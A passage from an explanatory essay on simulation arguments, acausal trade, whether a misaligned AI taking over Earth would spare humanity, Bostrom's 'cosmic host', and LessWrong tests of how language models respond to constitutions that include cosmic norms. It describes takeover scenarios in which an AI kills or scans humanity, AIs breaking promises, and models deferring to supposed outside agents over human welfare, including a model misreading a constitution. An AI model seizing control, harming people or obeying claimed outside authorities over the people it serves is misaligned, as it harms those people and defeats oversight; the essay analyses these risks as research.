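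F must also stay well above E/N as the future grows. If civilizations run a fixed number of simulations for research, F falls as N rises, and the two effects no longer cancel. Simulations that lasted for billions of years would also contain far futures of their own. Tomasik expects short simulations to be much more common because the same computer can run many more of them, but nobody knows what superintelligences would want to simulate.

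If we are in a simulation, near-term help also does good only if its recipients are simulated too. Some simulations might contain only one person, or only the guests at one party, and add everyone else when needed. Tomasik thinks most accurate simulations would include the whole human population, and probably many animals, because it may be hard to fake so many interactions. If simulations usually left out distant people and wild animals, helping them would do less good than the formula implies.

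Some people would also give simulated copies less weight, perhaps because they doubt that simulations are conscious or think that a thousand identical minds matter little more than one. Tomasik replies that even a modest chance that the copies matter is enough, since there may be so many of them. Another suggestion is that a mind counts in proportion to the energy its computation uses, so efficient simulations would count for less. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) answers that a billion simulations, each using a millionth of a brain's energy, would together still have a thousand times the weight of one brain.

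Finally, the simulators might undo some of our work. If we reduced wild-animal suffering by reducing the number of animals, Earth would take less computing power to simulate, and the simulators might use the freed power to run more Earths. Improving animals' lives would avoid much of this problem, provided it didn't greatly increase the computing power needed.

### The copies with the most at stake

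Someone who expects most of their copies to be simulated can still act as if they themselves are not simulated. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's remark that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because if you are right, your actions matter a lot. Similarly, an unsimulated copy may influence a whole civilization's future in space, while a simulated one influences a century or two on Earth.

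Tomasik's formula already accounts for this reply. All the short simulations contain FN of experience, which is at most N and probably far less. If far-future experience mattered as much per unit as ours and were as easy to influence, L/S would be about 1/F, or a million on Tomasik's estimate. Near-term help can matter more only if our influence on the far future is weak enough to offset its size. Tomasik suggests that preventing extinction may need a smaller discount than changing a civilization's values, because later generations can't reverse it in the same way. If D were 0.1 for preventing extinction, T were 1 and F were 10⁻⁶, preventing extinction would be worth 100,000 times as much as near-term help.

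The discount D affects how we should spend our efforts, but not how good the outcomes are. In the earlier example, aligned expansion scored 100, misaligned expansion 20 and extinction 0. If F is 10⁻⁶ and each unit of experience has the same value, a century or two of life in all the simulated Earths together is worth about 0.0001 on that scale, which is too little to change their order. The simulated lives could decide the order only if misaligned expansion and extinction were almost tied, for instance because the AI filled space with unfeeling machinery. Misaligned expansion would then gain a slight advantage if the AI let people live out their lives, but not if it killed everyone at once.

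The possibility of a simulation is therefore a much better reason for giving more weight to near-term welfare than for changing how we rank Earth's outcomes. How much more weight depends on whether we count our copies and on how many short simulations there are. The possibility also favours far-future work whose effects are likely to last, because as near-term welfare gets more weight, unreliable attempts to shape the future are the first to become less valuable than helping people and animals now.

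## Would a misaligned AI spare humanity because of agents elsewhere?

A misaligned AI that took over Earth might have a reason to leave humans alive if it wasn't sure whether it was in a simulation. It might also hope for a reward from civilizations that solved alignment elsewhere, or from aliens who wanted living humans or records of their minds. These reasons are based on the AI's own goals, so they could apply even if it cared nothing for humans.

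### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, combines a reward for sparing humanity with a misaligned AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. In this scenario, humanity, or a civilization like it, builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe. It then tests misaligned AIs by simulating many societies that are about to build AGI and letting one take over in each. To pass, the AI must stop anyone from building a rival, otherwise leave people alone, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the simulators' universe, and one that fails gets at best a server to run on.

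Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips takes over the real Earth. If it spares people, it loses one planet's worth of paperclips. If its world had been one of the simulations, sparing them would have gained it ten planets' worth. Let s be the probability it assigns to being in one of these simulations. Sparing people is better when 10s > 1 − s, or when s is above 1/11 (about 9%). If half of all civilizations solved alignment and each of those ran two simulations, s would be two thirds. An AI that has committed to sparing people can still take the rest of the universe.

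Rolf Nelson proposed a version of this idea in 2007, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* briefly discusses it as "anthropic capture". Matolcsi was answering Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued that decision theory won't save us from a misaligned AI. Soares and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, joined the debate in the comments on the post.

Soares objects that the number of simulations doesn't matter. An AI that wants paperclips anywhere in reality will judge a policy by how many it produces in total, and giving ten million planets to one simulated AI produces as many as giving ten planets to each of a million. Greenblatt agrees that civilizations could predict what the AI would do instead of simulating it. Matolcsi still wants many simulations, in case the first AI to take over reasons less carefully and considers only how likely it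 is to be in one. For a careful AI, the proposal is mutual insurance through acausal trade, in which civilizations that solve alignment give resources to the AIs in worlds that don't.

### What it costs to spare Earth

Giving up one planet would matter little to an AI, but sparing humanity might also delay its expansion into space, because the fastest way to launch probes may be to turn Earth into a factory that nobody can live on. On Ord's figures, each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the total. If a galaxy has 100 billion planets, a reward of ten planets for sparing humanity would make up for only about a thousandth of a second of delay.

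Matolcsi therefore expects to offer much more to an AI that cares about delay. Matolcsi estimates that if alien civilizations are also taking space, the loss from a year's delay would be at most one part in 100 million, because the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away.

Let c be the fraction of its resources that an AI loses by sparing people, p the share of worlds that solve alignment, and x the fraction of their resources that those worlds pay. If all worlds have equal resources, and the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, the payments cover the cost when

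px > (1 − p)c.

The table gives the smallest amount of resources that would be enough. The figure for a star is based on Soares's estimate that one star is about one part in 2⁷⁵ of what a civilization could own.

| Cost to the AI (c) | Payment if p = 50% | Payment if p = 1% | Payment if p = 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star: 1 in 4 × 10²² | 1 in 4 × 10²² | 1 in 4 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 4 × 10¹² |
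| A year's delay: 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 million | More than they own |
| A year's delay with alien rivals: 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | More than they own |

Greenblatt cautiously guesses that evolved life controls 1% of all resources and would give up a millionth of its share to save strangers. That amounts to one part in 100 million of all resources, which is only just enough for the year in the table that requires the most. Few people would be needed to provide it, though. If the 8 billion people alive today divided the universe equally, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million, and 8,000 would own one part in a million.

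An AI with rivals on Earth might lose far more by waiting. One commenter pointed out that if it spent a year working around humans, somebody could build a second hostile AI in that time.

### Luck or merit

The insurance works only if enough planets avoid an AI takeover. Greenblatt imagines three planets, each with a 50% chance of a takeover, whose inhabitants would all give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. If they agree that any planet that avoids a takeover will give resources to the AIs on the others in return for sparing the inhabitants, everyone survives unless AIs take over all three. Each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%.

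That calculation assumes the three results are independent. If they all depend on the same fact, such as how hard alignment is, the planets succeed or fail together and the agreement is worthless. Soares expects failures to be strongly correlated, and warns that giving ourselves a 50% chance doesn't mean half of all worlds like ours succeed.

Soares makes this point using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split history into branches. If we fail, nearly every branch that recently split from ours may fail too. If survival required 75 quantum coin tosses to go our way, the surviving branches could hardly secure one star for each failed branch, even if they traded away everything they had.

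Matolcsi and Greenblatt reply that anyone who believes this should doubt that their own safety work is worth doing. A single quantum event decades ago could have decided whether a particular researcher was born. If that researcher reduces the chance of takeover by one in 10 billion, at least roughly one branch in 10 billion must succeed, far more than one in 2⁷⁵. Soares accepts that branches that split off 50 years ago might well include survivors, but those survivors would be less like us and would have many more failed worlds to rescue. The reply also leaves a serious problem, because if only one branch in 10 billion succeeds, the survivors can compensate an AI for giving up stars but not for a year's delay (see the last column of the table).

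Competent civilizations might also refuse to insure incompetent ones. Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour in his throat who asks to join a healthy group's cancer insurance. Greenblatt answers that everyone would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before anybody smoked, and that an updateless civilization would keep to the agreement it would have made then. He guesses that even in the worst tenth of cases, 30% of civilizations in our position avoid takeover. If that is right, the survivors would easily have enough resources to insure the rest. But estimates of that share differ by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has a good way to settle the disagreement.

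### Who would pay?

A total utilitarian wouldn't give up ten planets to save one. The insurance therefore depends on people who care more about saving a world full of people than about having a few more planets. Matolcsi thinks a small minority would be enough, provided the rest let them use their own share for this. Soares suspects that one large universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. If so, the survivors might prefer to keep all their resources in their own universe.

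People who want this insurance now may also lose interest once they are safe. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult might well honour a vow to spend one part in 100 million on them. That seems plausible for an adult with more money than they can use, but less so for someone who could put every galaxy to good use. Matolcsi ended up promising only to support the plan if no serious new objection appears.

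The survivors could also help the victims without giving anything to the AI that killed them. They could simulate people who were about to die and let them wake up somewhere safe. Soares thinks distant sympathisers might prefer this. But it wouldn't help someone who wants to go on living in the same body on the same Earth, so anyone who traded with the AI to keep people alive on Earth would have to care about that wish too.

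### Competing offers

Other agents might want the AI to do something other than spare humanity. Soares imagines an AI in another failed world that offers two planets' worth of paperclips for one planet's worth of staples. Another commenter suggested that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own, in which young AIs do best by ignoring humans.

Matolcsi answers that most AIs would have no special interest in Earth. An AI that values all planets equally won't give up more than one planet to get Earth, whereas humans would give up ten because people live there. Many offers don't conflict, since the AI could make its staples on another planet. The real competitors would be agents who wanted our civilization itself for their own purposes.

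The civilizations rewarding the AI also have to offer something it wants, and they can't know which of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ possible goals it has. Matolcsi proposes that they simulate the development of misaligned AIs at random and give each one whatever it values. If 1% of failed worlds produce paperclip maximizers, about 1% of the rewards will be paperclips. Each kind of AI can then expect its fair share, even though the civilizations don't know which kind took over Earth. This seems a good answer, except for AIs whose goals are so terrible that decent people wouldn't help achieve them.

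### Could the AI tell that its world is real?

Matolcsi agrees with Soares that people using today's computers couldn't fool a superintelligence with a simulation, but expects a civilization with billions of stars to do much better. Such a civilization could even run the test on a physical planet under a false sky. The AI also has to commit itself before it can investigate, which would make the simulators' job easier.

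Soares raised the subtler objection that far more histories look plausible than physics produces. If the simulators have to guess among 2ᴺ plausible histories, any particular AI is about 2ᴺ times as likely to be real as to be one of their guesses. Matolcsi replied that a young AI can't tell which histories physics produces any better than the simulators can, so it can't use this fact.

Matolcsi then offered to bet $100 on who was right. While they were working out the terms, Soares conceded that this part of the argument was wrong, because the simulators wouldn't have to guess if they could watch real planets in their own territory and wait for someone to launch a misaligned AI. Soares still thinks it would be hard to fool a superintelligence with an artificial world.

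An AI might also dismiss all of this reasoning. Matolcsi considers this one of the more serious objections, since many people who are shrewd about politics would never give up something real because of an argument about simulators.

### Selling humans to aliens

Aliens watching a real planet have no need to hide. They could reward the AI with two stars after it gives its makers one, or they could arrive openly, buy the makers from the AI for one star and give them another to live on. Soares points out that the result is the same, and thinks such sales are more likely to decide what happens to us than insurance from distant worlds. An AI that expected to meet buyers would have a reason to preserve its makers so that it could sell them.

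A misaligned AI would probably keep records of people. It could scan everyone's brain and then kill them, avoiding most of the delay that sparing them would cause. It could also sell copies to several buyers, and Greenblatt estimates that running the copies decently would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe. Matolcsi would give ten planets for people left unharmed, but only two for digital copies with similar experiences. The extra eight planets wouldn't make up for even a thousandth of a second's delay. Buyers who wanted living people would have to offer vastly more, and the AI would have to predict that offer long before it met them, perhaps by hundreds of millions of years.

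Some buyers might give us good lives out of kindness, or in the hope that others would do the same for them. Other buyers might use human minds in ways we would hate. Soares mostly expects oblivion after a takeover, and otherwise something weird rather than nice. The prospect of a sale is therefore a better reason to expect information about us to survive than to expect us to survive, and it could make the future worse for the people in the records.

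*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes a broadcast asking aliens to treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well, and promising that we will treat their AIs the same way. The message would travel at the speed of light, so it would stay ahead of the AI's ships. It would also enter the AI's training data, as would two open letters that ask a future superintelligence to spare us, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* and *Epistle to the Successor*. Matolcsi likewise hopes that AIs will read the proposal and take it as evidence that civilizations like ours would reward AIs that spare their creators. The evidence is weak, because such a message takes little effort to write and frightened people would write one whether or not they would keep their side of the bargain.

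### Can an AI bind its future self?

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence wouldn't give up even a small amount of resources to keep a promise to humans. People can't tell an AI that will keep its word from one that won't. The supplement compares trusting an AI's promise to paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Buying makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80%, and dealers who notice that buyers can't tell the difference will show them the broken ones.

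This is a strong objection to releasing an AI in exchange for a share of the universe. It is weaker against the insurance argument, because mature civilizations elsewhere would do the checking instead of people on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that superintelligences could make binding deals by examining each other's minds.

Their other, more damaging point is that a young AI may sincerely make a promise that doesn't bind the superintelligence it becomes, much as adults don't feel bound by what they promised at the age of four. Matolcsi's test requires the AI to bind its later self with such a promise. Matolcsi replies that any sensible AI would want to solve this problem before building smarter successors. But an AI in a race might build them before it has a solution.

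Greenblatt also notes that an AI would give up the most by sparing people during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet be able to predict what distant civilizations would reward. If weapons of mass destruction improved its chance of winning, the offer of a few planets wouldn't persuade it not to use them. Matolcsi quotes with approval Paul Christiano's estimate that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and claims only to have a strong case against being more than 80% sure that it would kill everyone. Another commenter guessed that if nothing requiring fewer resources saved us, there would be a 30% chance of humanity largely surviving through some form of insurance.

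### Two different rankings

Someone who judges outcomes only by how many of the people alive today survive would score aligned expansion 100 and extinction 0. If a misaligned AI would certainly kill everyone, misaligned expansion also scores 0. If there is a 30% chance that it would spare everyone, misaligned expansion scores 30, or 15 if half of the people it would have spared die in the takeover. That is clearly better than extinction but still much worse than aligned expansion. This person also has an extra reason to work on alignment, because only worlds where alignment succeeds can offer misaligned AIs elsewhere something in return for sparing people.

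On the impartial total view, sparing Earth barely changes the scores. If ten billion people lived on Earth at a time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁷ lives. Bostrom's lower estimate for the whole future was 10³⁵ lives. On a scale where aligned expansion scores 100, sparing Earth adds about 10⁻¹⁶ to the score of misaligned expansion, which would matter only if misaligned expansion and extinction were otherwise tied.

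In another supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares object to misaligned AI on similarly impartial grounds. They expect it to take so many resources that no other kind of civilization could exist in its region, and a small reserve for humans wouldn't change that. Greenblatt considers a takeover worse than human extinction in a pandemic. After a pandemic, other primates would probably evolve and build a new civilization, and he would trust them with the future more than the AI.

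Payments could matter much more on the total view if they changed what the AI did with the galaxies. Matolcsi suggests offering a larger reward to an AI with horrible goals if it gives up whatever the payers find most objectionable. For example, an AI that would have filled space with suffering, an outcome scored at −50, might agree to use unfeeling machines instead, scored at 0. The gain would be 50 points, compared with 10⁻¹⁶ for sparing Earth. Such a deal is possible if the suffering is only a by-product of what the AI wants. If the AI wants the suffering itself, the payers may have nothing acceptable to offer.

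## Should a superintelligence be built to respect the norms of a wider cosmos?

An AI that wanted to deal with agents elsewhere might find that they already had rules. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that such rules may well exist, and that anyone who builds a superintelligence has reason to make it respect them. The *cosmic host* is Bostrom's name for whatever agents have preferences and agreements that prevail at the largest scale. They could be galaxy-sized civilizations, superintelligences, simulators, gods or a mixture. The argument has six premises:

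1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. It may not directly control every region, including ours.
3. It may care what happens in regions it doesn't control.
4. It may be able to influence those regions indirectly.
5. Its members may share norms.
6. We would have prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.

### Why there might be a host with norms

A host probably exists, because there could be one in many different ways. If we live in a simulation, there is at least one simulator. If space is flat or open, looks much the same everywhere and doesn't loop back on itself, it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. Some physical theories imply a vast number of other universes. A god would also count, as would a superintelligence that people build later. If each of these five possibilities had an independent 20% chance of being true, there would be a 67% chance that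 at least one was. The argument holds even if the observable universe contains no other advanced civilizations, and Bostrom thinks it arguably unlikely that it contains any.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics could further raise the odds that we are simulated. Suppose a quantum event with even odds decides whether anyone ever runs simulations, and simulators would create a million simulated people for each real one. If only one result happens, the chance that we are simulated is about 50% under SSA. If both happen in separate branches, simulated people outnumber real people by half a million to one, even though the branch with simulations has only half the weight. Bostrom adds that the expected number of simulated people is the same either way, so whether both results happen may make no practical difference to someone who judges outcomes impartially.

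The host might not control our region because it is too far away or because it chooses not to. Simulators, for example, might want to see what we do when they don't interfere. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but would refuse to use a drug that guaranteed it. A host that doesn't control our region could still care about the people here. One member of the host might also care how we behave because another member responds to our behavior.

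A distant host that controls places we care about could influence us by making what happens there depend on how it expects us to act, as in acausal trade. It might also gain direct control later, if it reached Earth or a superintelligence from Earth joined it.

Norms could form if the host's members came to want similar things as they developed, if those who met negotiated, or if those who couldn't meet predicted one another's choices. Even enemies might support a common norm, just as two countries at war may both wish that somebody strong enough would make them stop. Bostrom treats all this as possible, not established, and allows for anything from a fully unified host to one whose members work against each other.

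The prudential reason to respect such norms is that the host may affect things that matter to us. Bostrom also gives three possible moral reasons. Morality might partly consist of these norms. We might owe the host consideration, just as a passenger who is strong enough to close the window in a shared sleeping compartment still owes consideration to others who want it open. Or there might be moral truths that the host knows better than we do, since its members would know more than us about nearly everything else.

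The comparison with the train is weaker than it looks, because the passengers have said what they want, while the host, as far as we know, has asked us for nothing. Its knowledge of physics is also poor evidence that it acts morally, because an agent can understand what is right without caring about it.

### A good cosmic citizen

Bostrom infers that we should try to make any superintelligence a *good cosmic citizen*, one that follows the host's norms, cooperates widely and contributes something to others. Good citizens could keep some resources for their own purposes and have some say in the norms, but they wouldn't decide for themselves how much. Influence might depend on a civilization's population, energy or age, and Bostrom thinks we shouldn't insist on whichever system seems fairest to us.

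The host may want us to build such an AI. We have almost no power beyond the surface of one planet, and we neither know the host's norms nor feel much pressure to follow them. A superintelligence could work out those norms and act on them across our whole region. One that fully shared the host's aims would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, which limits how much harm it could do by the host's standards. An AI that shared those aims less fully could still be a useful trading partner, though one prone to conflict might be worse for the host than no superintelligence at all.

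On this view, delay matters mainly if it makes people less likely ever to build a superintelligence. Bostrom contrasts two six-month pauses. In the first, a developer with a year's lead stops to check its safety measures, and the pause ends by itself as competitors catch up. In the second, campaigners persuade governments to ban advanced AI worldwide for six months. Public hostility and the agencies enforcing the ban may then grow until the ban becomes permanent. The host might dislike the second pause much more than the first.

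The time itself seems less important, since even a century is tiny on an astronomical scale. But a host that cared about everyone now on Earth might mind the roughly 60 million human deaths a year. It might also care about digital minds. If the number of digital minds doubles every year, each year adds as much digital life as all previous years combined, so a one-year pause just before superintelligence could double the total lived before it arrives.

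A host could still accept a long delay if it made the AI more cooperative. Suppose the host values a cooperative superintelligence at 60, a hostile one at −60 and no superintelligence at 0. Suppose also that, without a pause, people have a 95% chance of building one, and that it would have a 60% chance of being cooperative. The expected value is then 11.4. If a pause raised the chance of cooperation to 70%, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of building a superintelligence stayed above 47.5%. If the host instead valued a hostile AI at 0, that chance would have to stay above about 81%. Bostrom finds it very unclear whether delay improves an AI's character. More time could help researchers solve alignment, but computing power would also accumulate and might make the eventual takeoff more explosive.

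### Modest goals and similar failures

The host may care less about exactly what an AI wants than about how many resources would satisfy it. Bostrom notes that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. An AI that valued every extra galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two. It would risk its only galaxy on a war that gave it a 2% chance of winning 100, which makes it a dangerous neighbour. Bostrom suggests that it may be technically easier to give an AI goals that a modest share of resources can satisfy than to align it fully with what humans want.

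If failed alignment usually produces AIs that want unlimited resources, the host has a reason to hope that we solve alignment. But if nearly every failure in the universe leads to the same goal, and most of the host's members are failed AIs, they may hope that we fail too, because they would gain an ally. Another failure would probably give them a rival if failures lead to several competing goals.

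AIs with similar goals aren't necessarily allies. An AI that wants high reward for itself gains nothing when people build another AI that wants high reward for *itself*. The host would prefer us to build one that wants existing AIs to get high reward. Failure on Earth would therefore please the host only if the shared goal were something like filling space with a particular kind of object, whoever makes it. Bostrom says only that we can't rule out this kind of convergence.

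### How the rankings compare

Bostrom's argument suggests a ranking of Earth's outcomes, though he doesn't give one himself. The table compares that ranking with one based only on the welfare of people alive today. It assumes a host that wants cooperation and a misaligned AI that kills everyone. It also includes *permanent abstention*, in which humanity survives but never builds a superintelligence.

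| Outcome | For people alive today | For the host |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned expansion, cooperative towards outsiders | Best | Best |
| Aligned expansion, quarrelsome towards outsiders | Nearly as good, since any war is probably far off | Possibly worse than no superintelligence |
| Misaligned expansion, cooperative towards outsiders | As bad as extinction | Good, unless killing its makers breaks the norms |
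| Misaligned expansion, hostile towards outsiders | As bad as extinction | Probably worst |
| Permanent abstention | In between, since lives continue much as now | A lost opportunity |
| Extinction without a successor | Worst | A lost opportunity, and worse than abstention if the host cares about people |

The two rankings disagree most about failures and about aligned AIs that treat outsiders badly, and less about abstention. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it immediately gives a higher life expectancy than never building it when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below 97%. If success added only 20 years,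 x would have to be below 33%.

That calculation leaves out future generations, as well as aliens, simulations and non-causal decision theory, which Bostrom sets aside as "arcane" but considers relevant and important. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. This resembles the voluntary pause by a leading developer, so two very different standards support roughly the same policy.

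Bostrom offers his argument about the host as an incomplete draft and doesn't claim to cover everything that matters to the decision. He also warns that "game theory may be morally suspect". The host might care about our attitudes and methods as well as the result, in which case coldly scoring outcomes by how much they would please the host could itself be a mistake.

### Norms that nobody has announced

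Even if a host almost certainly exists, we may have no norms to follow. Its members would also have to coordinate, want something from regions like ours, and have norms that give us a reason to obey. A superintelligence would have to be able to discover those norms. If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 24%.

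One response is to work out what the norms would probably be. Much like Critch's acausal normalcy, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* looks for moral answers that very diverse intelligent beings would converge on without communicating, given the pressures on successful civilizations to survive and grow. Both approaches have the same weaknesses, since our evidence comes from only one planet and broad rules wouldn't tell an AI how to divide a galaxy.

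We could instead postpone the decision and let a superintelligence investigate the norms. Bostrom sees two problems with this. Our successors might learn the norms and not care about them, so we may have to give an AI the right motives before we know what the norms require. Our successors might also learn so much about their own position that they lose a reason to cooperate, like the players in the earlier case who hear that others have defected.

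The host might also be divided or bad. Bostrom suggests that a good citizen could help end conflicts within a divided host, much as neutral countries provide aid and propose settlements, but admits that clumsy interference could make things worse. A bad host is a more serious problem. If most powerful agents are AIs that killed their makers, they might agree to protect one another's territory but nobody else's welfare. We might have to obey such a host to survive, but that would give us no moral reason to help it.

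No observation seems able to refute the idea as a whole. If we see no aliens, the host may be too far away for us to see, and if nobody intervenes in a disaster, the host may have chosen to hold back. *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (Cannon 2024), a sympathetic reply by a religious transhumanist, restates Bostrom's conclusions with "God" in place of "cosmic host" and finds that they fit Mormon belief well. Because the idea suits both a secular philosopher and a devout believer, it leaves open most of what an AI developer would need to know. Some parts of the argument are easier to test. For example, researchers could train many AI systems badly in different ways and see whether their goals turned out alike.

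Deference would also give attackers a new way to manipulate an AI. Anyone who convinced it that they spoke for the host, whether an alien sender, a hacker or its own developer, could give it orders. An AI that already wanted to do something could also persuade itself that the host approved. A sensible precaution is to let supposed cosmic norms add restrictions, such as avoiding wars and leaving room for others, but never excuse harm to people. Developers would still get most of the benefit of a cooperative AI with modest goals, which is worth having even if no host exists.

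### How language models respond

*Time to think about ASI constitutions* points out that Anthropic's early constitution for its Claude models mostly considers human welfare and leaves out anything like the host's values. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* tests what happens when a constitution includes them. It is part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong that also questions the theory's assumptions. For the test, six AI delegates amended a 37-clause document modelled on Anthropic's. Five represented human traditions, such as Kantian ethics and Buddhism, and one represented the host. A model then merged their amendments into two constitutions, one that put the chance that the host exists at 10% and another that put it at 90%.

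Leading models read a constitution, or none, and then responded to 30 dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, they chose between human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms. Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms 18% of the time, compared with 3–7% for two versions of Claude Opus and 0–11% for two versions of GPT-5. These are the changes in that share, in percentage points, with the 90% constitution:

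| Model | Change in choices of cosmic norms |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3 |

GPT-5.1 chose cosmic norms less often with the 90% constitution. Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 percentage points less often, mostly choosing to reduce suffering instead. Most models answered each dilemma only three times, so a 3-point change is about three answers out of 90 and could easily be chance.

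In one dilemma, cooperation required running a simulation in which trillions of minds suffered. Several models chose cosmic norms without a constitution but rejected them with the constitution's 90% version, because that version prioritized preventing severe suffering. One version of Qwen3 reasoned that tolerating such suffering would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation.

Gemini may have been responding to the decision theory in the constitution as well as the talk of aliens. A version that left out aliens and simulations, but told models to choose policies that would work for all similar agents, moved Gemini 3 Pro 25 points towards cosmic norms. That version also left out the priority on preventing suffering, which could explain part of the change. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, describes a further test with 81 questions about problems like Newcomb's. With the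 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory, and Claude Opus 4.5 moved 12 even though it still rarely chose cosmic norms.

These results are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Language models wrote both the dilemmas and the constitutions, and reading a document is very different from being trained on it. A useful control would be a constitution of the same length with its reasoning scrambled. If that changed Gemini's answers just as much, the decision theory probably didn't cause the change.

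The models were also better at criticising the idea than defending it. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated it, the one told to be more sympathetic had largely given in after about 24 turns. In a panel discussion, Gemini 3 Pro read the 10% constitution but insisted that it expressed something like 90% confidence in the host, and in one run it accused the other models of inventing a more comfortable document. This error happened in two runs, but later attempts to reproduce it failed, so it may have been a quirk of one version. Still, an AI should not yet be trusted to decide what the host wants if it can misread a plain statement of how likely the host is to exist.
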